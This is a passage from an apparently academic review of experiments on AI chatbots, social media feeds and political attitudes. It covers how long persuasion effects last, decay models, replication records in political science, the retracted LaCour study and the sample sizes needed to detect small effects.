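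In the pilot for the covert experiment, one group's chatbot was secretly slanted to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the comparison group's chatbot gave a balanced account of the same subject. Participants in either group could guess that the study was about social media, so that guess alone could not produce the 0.17 SD difference between the groups. Three weeks later, 0.10 SD of the difference remained.

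Delayed measurement helps because the wish to please probably fades once people have forgotten which view the chatbot promoted. A change in answers that lasts for weeks is therefore less likely to be a demand effect, but one that disappears could have been either a demand effect or a real change in attitude that wore off. Asking the same question repeatedly can also hide an effect, since people may feel they should give the same answer as before. For this reason, James Druckman and Thomas Leeper asked one key question only in the final survey of their study on how long the effects of political messages last.

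Behavioral measures are a useful check on survey answers when participants don't think of their behavior as another answer. The browser extension in the X study recorded likes, reshares and time on the site, and few participants would have thought of scrolling past a post as a way to please the researchers. The preprint reports no significant change in these measures, so they neither confirm nor contradict the warmer ratings.

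Researchers could also build the bounding method into an AI experiment with little extra work. After recording each person's ordinary answer, they could tell some people that they expect a high answer and others that they expect a low one, then ask the question again. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth used a similar design. The hint doesn't affect the main result because it comes after the ordinary answer is recorded. In a feed experiment, researchers could then measure how sensitive thermometer answers are to stated expectations, instead of borrowing an estimate from economic games.

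A natural field experiment, in which people go about their ordinary activities without knowing they are being studied, gives the most complete protection, because people can't try to please researchers they don't know about. But running one on a feed or a chatbot means giving up informed consent. List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, warns against treating the popularity of these designs as a judgment on lab experiments, because each type of experiment identifies something the others can't. Attitude scales are difficult to use in a natural field experiment. A platform can secretly change what people see, but once it asks how warmly they feel toward the other party, they have reason to suspect they are being studied.

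## How long measured effects last

A survey weeks after the treatment helps to rule out demand effects and shows whether any effect remains. Whether an effect survives after the treatment stops is easy to confuse with whether it holds or grows while the treatment continues. A chatbot conversation in September matters to a November election only if its effect lasts until then. A new feed ranking could matter even if its effect would vanish within days of the platform switching it off, because the platform may never do so.

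### Party feelings after a single treatment

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how long effects last, pooling 77 treatments from 25 published studies. These included correcting mistaken beliefs about the other party, encouraging conversations with opponents, and calls for civility from party leaders. Their average effect of 5.4 points decayed within two weeks. Rovine's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania, where Lelkes works, reports that three-quarters of the effect had disappeared after one week. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the 5.4 points would become 1.35 after one week and about 0.3 after two.

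In the 2024 megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 participants again about two weeks later. They followed up ten of the treatments that had reduced animosity, including the seven strongest. Six of the ten still had a significant effect, and on average 32 percent of the original reduction remained. That is more than the meta-analysis would predict, perhaps because the researchers mostly followed up their best treatments.

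The megastudy's effects on other attitudes faded at different rates. For support for undemocratic candidates, 42 percent of the original effect remained, compared with 53 percent for support for partisan violence and only 7 percent for support for undemocratic practices. The figure for violence is weak evidence of a lasting effect, since the largest original effect was 2.8 points and half of that is hard to tell from zero. Of the ten effects on violence and undemocratic practices that the team retested, one was still significant.

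The effects of talking with AI about the other party seem to fade just as fast. Lira Luttges and colleagues tested this in a follow-up experiment with 1,104 Democrats. After five minutes with the Republican bot, people rated Republicans 9.75 degrees warmer than they did after a chat about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 1.03 degrees, with an interval from −0.41 to 2.47. Many of the later ratings were bunched at the bottom of the scale, which can distort a comparison of averages, so the researchers also compared people's ranks and found that about 21 percent of the effect remained.

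Effects don't obviously last longer when people talk to a person instead of a bot. In Santoro and Broockman's *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, supporters of opposing parties talked to each other about their perfect day. Polarization fell by as much as it had risen in roughly two decades, but the effect was gone within three months.

### Conversations about facts and policies

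The effects of AI conversations on other subjects have lasted longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth, and the reduction showed no sign of shrinking two months later.

Effects on policy opinions fall somewhere in between. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted participants a month after they had argued with GPT-4o about British political issues and found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. An initial shift of 9 points would therefore be 3 or 4 points a month later, which is still sizable for one conversation.

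The longest follow-up so far appears in the latest version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI models with expert persuaders. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and the lower end of the interval for the AI models is close to zero.

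Participants in the charity experiment also received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the original conversation. Neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. The charity keeps donations already made after the persuasion wears off, but a change in attitude affects what someone does only if it lasts until they have a chance to act on it.

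In Velez and colleagues' side experiment on social media, the effect of the secretly slanted chatbot fell from 0.168 SD among 2,922 people to 0.101 SD among the 2,504 who answered again three weeks later.

| Treatment | Outcome | Delay | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 treatments, pooled by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood | Party animosity | 1 week | 25% |
| Chat with a bot from the other party (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | Warmth toward the other party | 1 week | 11%, or 21% by rank |
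| Megastudy treatments (Voelkel and colleagues) | Party animosity | 2 weeks | 32% |
| Slanted chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | Views on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| GPT-4o (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | Policy opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Several AI models (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | Policy opinions | 5–10 months | 14% |

### Why beliefs might outlast feelings

The table suggests that feelings toward parties fade faster than opinions on policies, and the conspiracy experiment suggests that beliefs about facts may last longest. One plausible reason is that daily exposure to politics restores people's earlier feelings toward parties. An American who warms to the other party will probably read several reasons to dislike it within days, while someone who has changed their mind about a conspiracy theory or a British policy may not hear the subject mentioned for months.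 In Rovine's article, Lelkes similarly blames political and media systems that "thrive on outrage."

Another possible reason is that thermometer ratings partly reflect what is on people's minds at the time. In a blog post about the meta-analysis, *Experiments Can’t Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2025), the sociologist Turgut Keskintürk argues that the treatments briefly make certain considerations easier to recall but don't change people's long-standing dispositions. If a video reminds someone of a likable neighbor who votes for the other party, the rating will rise, then drop again once the person stops thinking about the neighbor. The effect of learning a fact can last longer, because a person who remembers the fact still has a reason for the new belief.

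Keskintürk goes further and claims that experiments "simply cannot change dispositions." The follow-up on policy opinions is evidence against such a general claim, since part of the AI models' effect remained after most of a year. His claim is more plausible for feelings about political parties, where nobody has shown a similarly lasting effect.

Some evidence also contradicts a neat division between beliefs and feelings. In the megastudy, two of the six treatments that reduced support for undemocratic practices worked by correcting mistaken beliefs about the other party, yet less of the effect persisted on that outcome than on any other. People may have remembered the correction but still moved back toward their earlier attitude. Some effects that have little to do with facts have also lasted. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026),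 an AI dialogue raised people's ratings of their own intellectual humility by 0.187 points relative to a comparison group, and the difference was the same 14 days later.

That result is imprecise. The experiment had 400 participants, and the 95 percent interval for the change between the two surveys runs from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk by half without the researchers detecting it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar result for moral judgments after two weeks. That study had only about 50 participants, and the p-value at follow-up was 0.043 after the researchers removed two outliers.

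The comparison between beliefs and feelings also relies on studies that differ in many other ways. Many of the party treatments were short videos or texts, while the conversations about policy lasted nine minutes or more. A fair test would track both a belief and a feeling after the same conversation. Lira Luttges and colleagues came close with an experiment in which ten minutes with the bot made people's guesses about the other party's environmental views more accurate and increased their warmth toward that party. But they measured both only immediately afterward, and their one-week follow-up reports only warmth.

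### What repeated doses should do

If an effect loses the same proportion of its size in each equal period, its decay is exponential and it has a half-life, the time it takes to shrink by half. An effect that starts at E₀ and has a half-life of h weeks will, after t weeks, be

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/h).

For the side experiment on social media, 0.101 / 0.168 = 60 percent of the effect was left after three weeks. The half-life is therefore

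h = 3 × ln 2 / ln(0.168 / 0.101) ≈ 4.1 weeks,

and the share retained from one week to the next is r = 0.60^(1/3) ≈ 0.84.

Now suppose that people get the same treatment every week and that each dose adds as much as the first. If one dose has an effect D, the total just after the nth dose is

D × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

With r = 0.84, this comes to almost 5 times D after eight weeks and levels off at a little over 6 times D. A weekly conversation with an effect of 0.168 SD would eventually move the average person by about 1 SD, which is a very large shift for a political attitude. If anything like this happened in practice, single-conversation experiments would greatly understate how much a chatbot could change its regular users' attitudes.

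The starting figures are rough. The interval around the later effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.18 SD, so even if we treat the first measurement as exact, the half-life could be as short as about one week, or the effect might not decay at all. Effects on party feelings probably decay much faster. If 25 percent of an effect remains after a week, the half-life is three and a half days, and the combined effect of weekly doses levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.3 times the effect of a single dose.

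Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood ran two experiments on whether the effects of treatments add up. One, with more than 5,000 people, tested "booster shots," which repeated a treatment over time. The other, with 3,500 people, tested stacking, which gave several treatments in one sitting. Neither approach produced substantially larger or more durable reductions in animosity.

The booster result clearly conflicts with a sixfold build-up. If 84 percent of the effect lasted from one week to the next, a second dose a week after the first would raise a 5.4-point effect to nearly 10 points. If 25 percent lasted, the second dose would raise the effect to only about 6.8 points, and a gain that small would be easy to miss. So the booster result alone could just mean that changes in party feelings fade quickly.

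Fast decay can't explain the stacking result, because an effect has no time to fade within one sitting. If each treatment added its full effect, two average ones would have reduced animosity by about 11 points. A more likely explanation is that the second treatment does much the same thing as the first, so thinking of a second likable opponent adds little. In that case, the assumption that every dose adds D is wrong, and the formula overstates the build-up whatever the half-life.

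The weekly surveys in the covert-chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues offer a different check. Over the eight weeks, the covert group averaged about 1.4 conversations per person in which the chatbot argued its side. If each conversation had shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD and that shift had faded with a half-life of four weeks, the average effect would have reached about 0.13 SD by the seventh week. The weekly estimates stayed close to zero, with standard errors of at most 0.02 SD, so the data rule out a build-up of that size.

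These results don't rule out a much weaker effect. If each passing mention had an effect of 0.02 SD, the predicted rise would be too small to distinguish from noise. The effects of the mentions may also have faded faster than a weekly retention of 84 percent implies. At that rate, a week-old effect should be only 16 percent smaller than a fresh one, but the complier effect was 0.14 SD among people with an opening in the last day before the final survey and 0.087 SD among those with an opening in the last seven days. These estimates are imprecise, so they are only weak evidence of faster decay.

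Exponential decay fits the longest follow-up badly. The one-month figures for GPT-4o imply a half-life of about three weeks. At that rate, a 12.9-point effect would fall to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but the measured effect was 1.9 points. Most of a persuasive conversation's effect seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part persists.

The part of the effect that lasts could matter more in the long run. If each long conversation produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and these shifts added up, ten conversations over a few years would move someone 19 points. Research so far has not shown that they would add up. The stacking experiment gives some reason to doubt it, but that experiment was about party animosity and did not use long arguments with an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say future work should test repeated conversations.

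### Treatments that never stop

Decay may not matter for feed changes if, as Stray and colleagues argue, a platform can simply leave the new ranking running. They are right that an effect can be real and useful even if it depends entirely on continued treatment. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) shows how much results with and without the treatment can differ. Over four weeks, people judged whether items were true, sometimes with a chatbot's help. The chatbot consistently corrected their mistakes while they were using it, and its influence may even have grown. But when they judged new items alone later in the same session, their accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points from each week to the next. Fatigue may explain part of this, as the researchers acknowledge, but testing people only with the chatbot available would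 have missed the decline.

Decay still limits how large the effect of a permanent change can become. Suppose a calmer feed increases people's warmth by the same small amount every day, and each day's increase fades like the party treatments in the meta-analysis, with a quarter left after a week. After seven days, the total effect has reached 75 percent of its maximum. The week-long experiment on X found a warming of 2.11 degrees, so the maximum would be 2.11 / 0.75 ≈ 2.8 degrees, and leaving the ranking on for another ten years would add only 0.7 degrees. If the increases faded as slowly as views on social media did, the first week would produce only 16 percent of the maximum, which would be above 13 degrees.

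The six-month experiment allows a rough test. Its participants spent about a fifth as much time in a treated feed each day, so the predicted warming is about 0.6 degrees if effects decay fast and about 2.7 if they decay slowly. The measured warming was around 0.7. That fits fast decay much better, but the estimate is imprecise, most of the rankers were quite different from the one on X, and a fifth of the exposure may not produce a fifth of the daily effect.

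On this account, leaving a ranking change in place would keep party feelings slightly warmer but would not make them warmer each year. That may be enough for the change's supporters, but the lack of further warming is another reason not to describe such effects as reversing years of polarization.

Neither of the main feed experiments measured how long effects last after the new ranking stops. Participants in the six-month study were still using the altered feeds when they answered the surveys, so its results apply only to people under treatment. Participants in the X study answered the final survey the day after their feeds went back to normal. An effect with a half-life of three and a half days would lose only 18 percent in that day, so it would still have shown up in the survey even if almost nothing remained two weeks later.

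The effect may also have changed during those six months, since people may get used to a calmer feed. Comparing the November and January effects could test this, but the comparison would be imprecise. The pooled estimate for the party gap had a standard error of 0.79 degrees. If the two surveys were equally precise and independent, the difference between their estimates would have a standard error of about 1.6 degrees, which is larger than the whole effect.

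A feed can also have lasting effects that don't depend on memory. After Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's algorithm, for example, people kept following the activists they had followed while it was on. A calmer ranking might also lead people to follow different accounts, and its effect could then continue after the ranking ends. To test this, researchers would have to record whom people follow as well as how they feel.

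### A schedule that could answer both questions

An experiment could separate the two questions by withdrawing the treatment from some participants at random. Researchers would give two-thirds of the participants the new feed for three months, then return half of them to the ordinary feed while the other half kept the new one for another three months. The remaining third would have the ordinary feed throughout.

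Surveys one, two, four, eight and twelve weeks after people get the new feed would show how quickly the effect grows and where it levels off. After the feed is withdrawn from some of them, further surveys would be useful at one day, one week, two weeks, one month and three months. The early ones matter most for party feelings, because a study with its first survey after a month would probably find no effect and give little indication of how quickly it had faded. Comparisons with people who never had the new feed would show whether the effect lasts among those who kept it and whether any of it remains among those who lost it.

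Ten surveys in six months would remind everyone what the study was about and encourage them to repeat their earlier answers. Researchers could avoid much of this by surveying everyone only at the start, at the withdrawal and at the end, and a different random subset on each of the other dates.

The main obstacle is sample size. The demotion experiment on X had 727 participants and a standard error of about 1 degree. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-degree effect, half the size of the original, a comparison needs a standard error of about 0.36 degrees, which requires about eight times as many people. With three groups, around 8,500 participants would have to respond on each key date, and surveying only a subset on other dates would make those estimates less precise. The last main survey of the six-month experiment received fewer than 4,000 responses.

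Withdrawing the treatment is technically easy. A browser extension can stop reordering posts but stay installed, so participants would have no obvious sign of the change, and researchers could keep recording what participants see and share.

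## What the replication record in political science implies

Political scientists have long run studies with too few participants, which is one reason some of their findings fail when other researchers check them. Researchers can check a finding in three ways. They can rerun the original code on the original data to see whether it produces the published numbers. They can analyze the same data in other reasonable ways to see how much the result depends on the choices made in the original analysis. Or they can repeat the study with new people, which is the only check that shows whether the effect appears again.

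### Results of the three checks

In April 2026, *Nature* published large studies of each kind. Three of them came from SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part in checking claims published in social science journals between 2009 and 2018.

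Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, obtained data from the original researchers for 54 percent of papers in political science (including public administration), compared with 24 percent across all fields. They tested roughly 42 political science papers and reproduced the published results at least approximately (with effects within 15 percent of the originals) for 83 percent of them, and exactly for 65 percent.

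Journal rules may explain part of the field's relatively good record. In *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, Saunders notes that in 2015 the *American Journal of Political Science* began checking authors' code before publication, and sees "a story about incentives, not about virtue." Across all fields, 65 to 72 percent of the tested papers from journals with sharing rules reproduced exactly, compared with 40 percent from journals without them. But the journals with rules were mostly in economics and political science, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

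*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) examined 110 more recent articles, 31 of them in political science, from journals that require authors to share data and code. The team could reproduce the published results 85 percent of the time. They then reanalyzed the data with different control variables, samples or statistical methods. In political science, 78 percent of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, compared with 71 percent in economics.

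In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, the SCORE study of reanalysis, Aczel and colleagues (2026) had at least five analysts independently reanalyze each of 100 studies. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested the claims of 164 papers on new data.

| Check | Studies | Result |
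|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | About 42 political science papers (Miske and colleagues) | 83% at least approximately reproduced, 65% exactly |
| Same data, same analysis | 110 articles in economics and political science (Brodeur and colleagues) | 85% reproduced |
| Same data, other analyses | 327 reanalyses of significant results in political science (Brodeur and colleagues) | 78% still significant in the same direction |
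| Same data, other analyses | 100 studies from all the social sciences (Aczel and colleagues) | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion, 34% nearly the same estimate |
| New data | 15 political science papers (Tyner and colleagues) | 52% replicated |

With only 15 papers, the replication rate for political science could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 77 percent. The drop in effect size matters at least as much. The median correlation in these papers fell from 0.16 in the originals to 0.05 in the replications. For an experiment with two equal groups, those correlations correspond to effects of about 0.32 SD and 0.10 SD, and the smaller effect is roughly the size of the shift in the reranking experiment on X. Some of the decline was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates.

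Sensitivity to analysts' choices is a particular concern for effects as small as those in feed experiments. Aczel and colleagues counted two estimates as nearly the same if they were within 0.05 SD of each other, and two-thirds of the reanalyses fell outside that range. The six-month feed experiment found an effect of 0.027 SD. If analysts' choices changed its estimate as much as they changed the typical estimate in SCORE, they could easily erase the effect or triple it.

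Analysts' choices probably matter less in a randomized experiment, where analysts don't need to make dissimilar groups comparable. Most of the studies that Brodeur and colleagues reanalyzed were not experiments. But in an experiment with attitude scales, analysts still have to choose which questions go into the index. When reanalysts changed how they measured the outcome, only 45 percent of significant results survived, the lowest rate for any kind of change. Those reanalyses were all in economics. Even a preregistered index might give a different answer from another reasonable one.

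### Survey experiments on different samples

Survey experiments have a much better record when researchers repeat them on different kinds of people. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, compared effects in convenience samples, such as online workers who volunteer for small tasks, with effects in samples of the general population. Across 20 experiments, the two sets of effects correlated at 0.75. Random error in both sets lowers the correlation, so the true effects probably agreed more closely.

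Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, repeated 27 experiments from nationally representative samples on online convenience samples, with 101,745 responses in total. The results matched closely even though the samples differed considerably. They attribute this to the treatments affecting most kinds of people about equally. If a message moves young and old people by 3 points each, a sample with too many young people will still show a 3-point effect. Every estimate in the paper also reproduces exactly from the archived data, though a later *Errata* lists 16 corrections to labels, references and descriptions.

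Paid online participants differ from other people, which is a common criticism of AI persuasion studies, but the replication record suggests that the difference matters little for a typical survey experiment. Another criticism is that people rarely have such conversations with AI unless someone pays them. The record can't be used to test this, because every experiment in these comparisons took place inside a survey.

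The agreement between samples can be consistent with a replication rate of about one-half. The studies SCORE tested were more varied, and all of them had reported positive results. A small original study can also fail to replicate by chance alone, even if its treatment works equally well on everybody.

### Missing results and low power

Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits measured how many null results never appear in print. They used the records of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a US program that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. The records list every experiment, published or not. In their 2014 study of 221 of these experiments, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Null results therefore went unpublished mainly because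 researchers did not write them up, rather than because journals rejected them.

Brodeur and colleagues found another sign of selection. Published test statistics bunched just past the significance threshold, but the bunching disappeared when other teams reanalyzed the data.

The largest experiments on AI and feeds are probably less exposed to selective publication. A team that has spent years and hundreds of thousands of dollars on an experiment has a strong reason to publish it whatever the result, and the Meta experiments, the X algorithm study and the covert-chatbot study all reported null or very small effects. A chatbot experiment with 50 or 400 participants is much easier to abandon, so the small experiments that are published may be unrepresentative.

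Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if a true effect of a given size exists. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Vincent Arel-Bundock and colleagues examined more than 16,000 hypothesis tests from about 2,000 political science articles. The median test had about 10 percent power, and only about one in ten reached the conventional target of 80 percent. The researchers also surveyed specialists in political science methods, most of whom greatly overestimated the field's power.

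### A canvassing study nobody could check

The best-known failure in this field involved a feeling thermometer. In December 2014, *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at UCLA, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. It reported that talking with a canvasser for about 20 minutes could change voters' views on same-sex marriage. When the canvasser was gay, the change supposedly lasted nine months and spread to others in the household. This would have been remarkable, since most effects on political attitudes fade within weeks.

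David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, wanted to run a study similar to LaCour's. In their pilot, far fewer people agreed to take the survey than LaCour had reported. The survey company he was supposed to have used told them it had no knowledge of the project. In May 2015, they and Peter Aronow published a report on irregularities in the data. The first round of thermometer ratings was statistically indistinguishable from ratings in an existing national survey. The later changes looked like random noise from a perfect bell curve, whereas real thermometer answers are less regular because people favor round numbers.

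Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and it did so that month. The retraction notice cited false statements about participant payments and funding, as well as LaCour's inability to produce the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction.

In 2016, Broockman and Kalla published their own experiment, *Durably reducing transphobia*, also in *Science*. They recruited 1,825 registered voters in the Miami area for what appeared to be an unrelated online survey, then randomly assigned them to a conversation about prejudice against transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. The 56 canvassers spoke with 501 of the voters, for about ten minutes each. Prejudice fell by more than Americans' average decline in homophobia between 1998 and 2012, and the effect was still there three months later. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers were effective, contrary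 to the 2014 paper's claim that a lasting change required a canvasser from the group being discussed.

So a brief conversation can have a lasting effect on an attitude scale, as the 2014 paper claimed, but the paper provided no evidence for this because its data were invented. Rerunning the code on an invented dataset will reproduce the published numbers, and reanalyzing the data may make them look even more solid. The fabrication was discovered only because someone tried to repeat the study.

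Survey outcomes are unusually exposed to this kind of failure. If a researcher claims to have raised turnout, anyone with the list of participants can check public records to see whether they voted. If the researcher claims that participants became 5 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer, the only evidence is a file of answers that the researcher holds. Such a file is also easier to fake convincingly than it was in 2014, because a language model can produce answers with plausible clusters, errors and changes of mind.

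Some safeguards don't require outsiders to see anyone's private answers. A survey company could store a digital fingerprint of the data when researchers first download it. If anyone later changed even one answer, the data would no longer match the fingerprint. *Data-NoMAD* (2025), which cites the report on the LaCour data, presents a tool meant to increase confidence in the integrity of survey data. A fingerprint can't show that the people answering were real, so a funder might also have an independent team contact a random sample of participants and ask whether they took part.

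### What campaigns achieve

Campaign research gives some idea of how large persuasion effects usually are. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, testing treatments including door-to-door visits, phone calls, mail and advertising. Its best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Some effects appeared when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the results immediately, but these had faded by the election. Effects were larger in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

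Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 campaign advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. The average advertisement changed how favorably people viewed a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale (just over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100). It changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Effects varied little between parties, between battleground states and others, or between attacks and positive messages. The experiments took place in online surveys, where people were almost certain to see the advertisement, so the same advertisement probably had a smaller effect on television.

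The results for AI fit this record better than one might expect. In survey experiments, chatbots moved support for presidential candidates by only 2 to 3 points but had much larger effects on support for a little-known ballot measure. Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern in campaigns. AI does seem more persuasive than an advertisement when people pay attention to it. But if a new study reported that a chatbot had changed many votes in a presidential election, it would contradict dozens of field experiments, and readers should want more than one survey before believing it.

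### How many people a small effect requires

Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two groups of equal size and want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5 percent level. The number of people they need in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent target. For an effect of 0.03 SD, about the size found in the six-month feed experiment, n = 15.7 / 0.0009 ≈ 17,400. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

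Asking the same question before the treatment helps a great deal. If the first and last answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first removes a share r² of the variance, and the requirement becomes

n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d².

| Effect | No earlier answer | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 SD (six months of altered feeds) | 17,400 | 13,100 | 6,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.08 SD (a week of fewer hostile posts) | 2,450 | 1,840 | 880 | 470 |
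| 0.36 SD (one openly persuasive conversation) | 121 | 91 | 44 | 23 |

*People needed in each of two groups for 80 percent power.*

A correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers is realistic for party thermometers. In the demotion experiment on X, adjusting for earlier answers seems to have roughly halved the standard error, which implies that 1 − r² ≈ (1.0 / 1.9)² ≈ 0.28, so r ≈ 0.85. Even so, that experiment had only about 360 people per group, too few for 80 percent power to detect the effect it found.

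These numbers refer to people who answer the final survey. In the six-month experiment, the last main survey received 22 percent as many responses as the one at sign-up. At that rate, a team that wanted 6,300 people in each of two groups at the end would have to sign up about 57,000. Comparing five new rankers with an ordinary feed would require six groups of that size, or about 170,000 sign-ups.

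*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends combining the baseline survey with online recruitment from a defined list such as the voter file, an index that averages several questions, and a placebo. An index contains less random error than a single question, so its baseline values predict the final ones better.

A placebo conversation also reduces the number of voters an experiment needs. In the Miami experiment, only 27 percent of the assigned voters came to the door. Without the placebo, the researchers could not have known who in the comparison group would have answered the door, so they would have had to compare everyone, including the 73 percent who never met a canvasser. Detecting the diluted effect would have required 1 / 0.27 ≈ 3.7 times as many voters.

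A covert-chatbot experiment could use this idea. In both groups, the software would record every moment when the hidden instruction would have let the chatbot raise the subject, but the chatbot would raise it only in the treated group. Researchers could then compare the two groups using only the people who had such a moment.

### Why results near the threshold tend to shrink

Low power has a less obvious consequence. When a study is too small to detect the true effect reliably, it will usually reach significance only when chance has pushed the estimate up. Take a study like the demotion experiment on X, with a standard error of 1 degree, where an estimate has to exceed 1.96 degrees to be significant:

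| True effect (degrees) | Chance of a significant result in the right direction | Average significant estimate (degrees) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.4 | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 52% | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 85% | 3.3 | 1.1 times |

If the true effect is half a degree, any statistically significant estimate from this study would overstate its size. At the 10 percent power that Arel-Bundock and colleagues found for the median political science test, significant estimates would be nearly four times the size of the true effect on average.

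Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated the chance that a result with a given p-value would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated the study with the same number of people. At p = 0.05, the chance ranged from 10 to 25 percent across psychology, social science experiments and experimental economics, and was 34 percent for randomized trials in a broader set of economics papers. In experimental economics, it rose to only 40 percent at p = 0.01. They predicted the outcomes of replications that other teams had already run more accurately than prediction markets did.

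Publication bias does not explain these low figures. Journals may publish too many results with p = 0.04 and too few with p = 0.4, but this doesn't change the share of results at p = 0.04 that reflect a large true effect. Vu and Faridani stress that in most of the failures, the original study would have overstated a real effect rather than reported a false positive.

In the final survey of Piccardi and colleagues' X study, the p-value was 0.035 for the demotion experiment and 0.036 for the experiment that added hostile posts. If feed experiments resembled experimental economics, each result would have a 25 to 40 percent chance of reaching significance again in a study of the same size. A failed replication would therefore be weak evidence against the original finding. In Vu and Faridani's example, where the original result has p = 0.05, a failed replication raises the probability that the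 true effect is close to zero only from 16 to 21 percent, while a successful one lowers it to 2 percent.

We can estimate how much the X results might shrink. Suppose that the true effects of various feed changes are spread around zero with an SD of τ = 1 degree, which is roughly what the other feed experiments suggest. For an estimate with standard error s, the best guess at the true effect is then

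estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²).

The warming of 2.11 degrees, with s = 1.0, becomes about 1.1. The cooling of 2.48 degrees, with s = 1.2, becomes about 1.0.

That treats each experiment in isolation, which is too harsh because the second worked much like a successful replication. If reducing hostile posts warms people as much as increasing them cools people, the two experiments combine into a single estimate of about 2.3 degrees, with a standard error of about 0.8. The best guess of the true effect is then 1.4 degrees, or 2.0 with τ = 2. The questions inside the feed also gave p-values further from the threshold, 0.002 and 0.011, although the same people answered them. An effect of between 1 and 2 degrees seems a fair reading, and a repeat of the study should have a sample large enough to detect 1 degree.

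The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues had more participants but a smaller estimated effect, 0.027 SD. Its p-value of about 0.02 puts that estimate roughly 2.3 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 0.027 SD, a second experiment of the same size would have about a 64 percent chance of a significant result, and a lower chance if the true effect is smaller.

Studies of open persuasion are much less vulnerable to this problem. Detecting an effect of 0.36 SD takes about 120 people per group, and the main experiments had hundreds or thousands, so this kind of exaggeration can't explain their results.

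### When the treatment no longer exists

A political scientist can repeat the Miami experiment by training new canvassers with the same script, but a company may have withdrawn the model used in a chatbot experiment two years ago. Feed experiments are even harder to repeat, because platforms adjust their feeds constantly and seldom announce the changes. Piccardi and colleagues count these changes among the obstacles to research on feeds.

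Tyner and colleagues describe an older version of this problem. Suppose a 2009 study of American political behavior showed people President Obama. Whether a replication today should show them Obama again or the current president depends on whether the original claim was about Obama or about presidents. AI researchers face the same choice. A claim about GPT-4o has to be tested with GPT-4o, but a claim about chatbots in general should hold for whichever model people use now, and a failure with the new model would be informative. Papers in this field often name the model in the methods section but refer only to "AI" in the title, so it isn't always clear which claim they are making.

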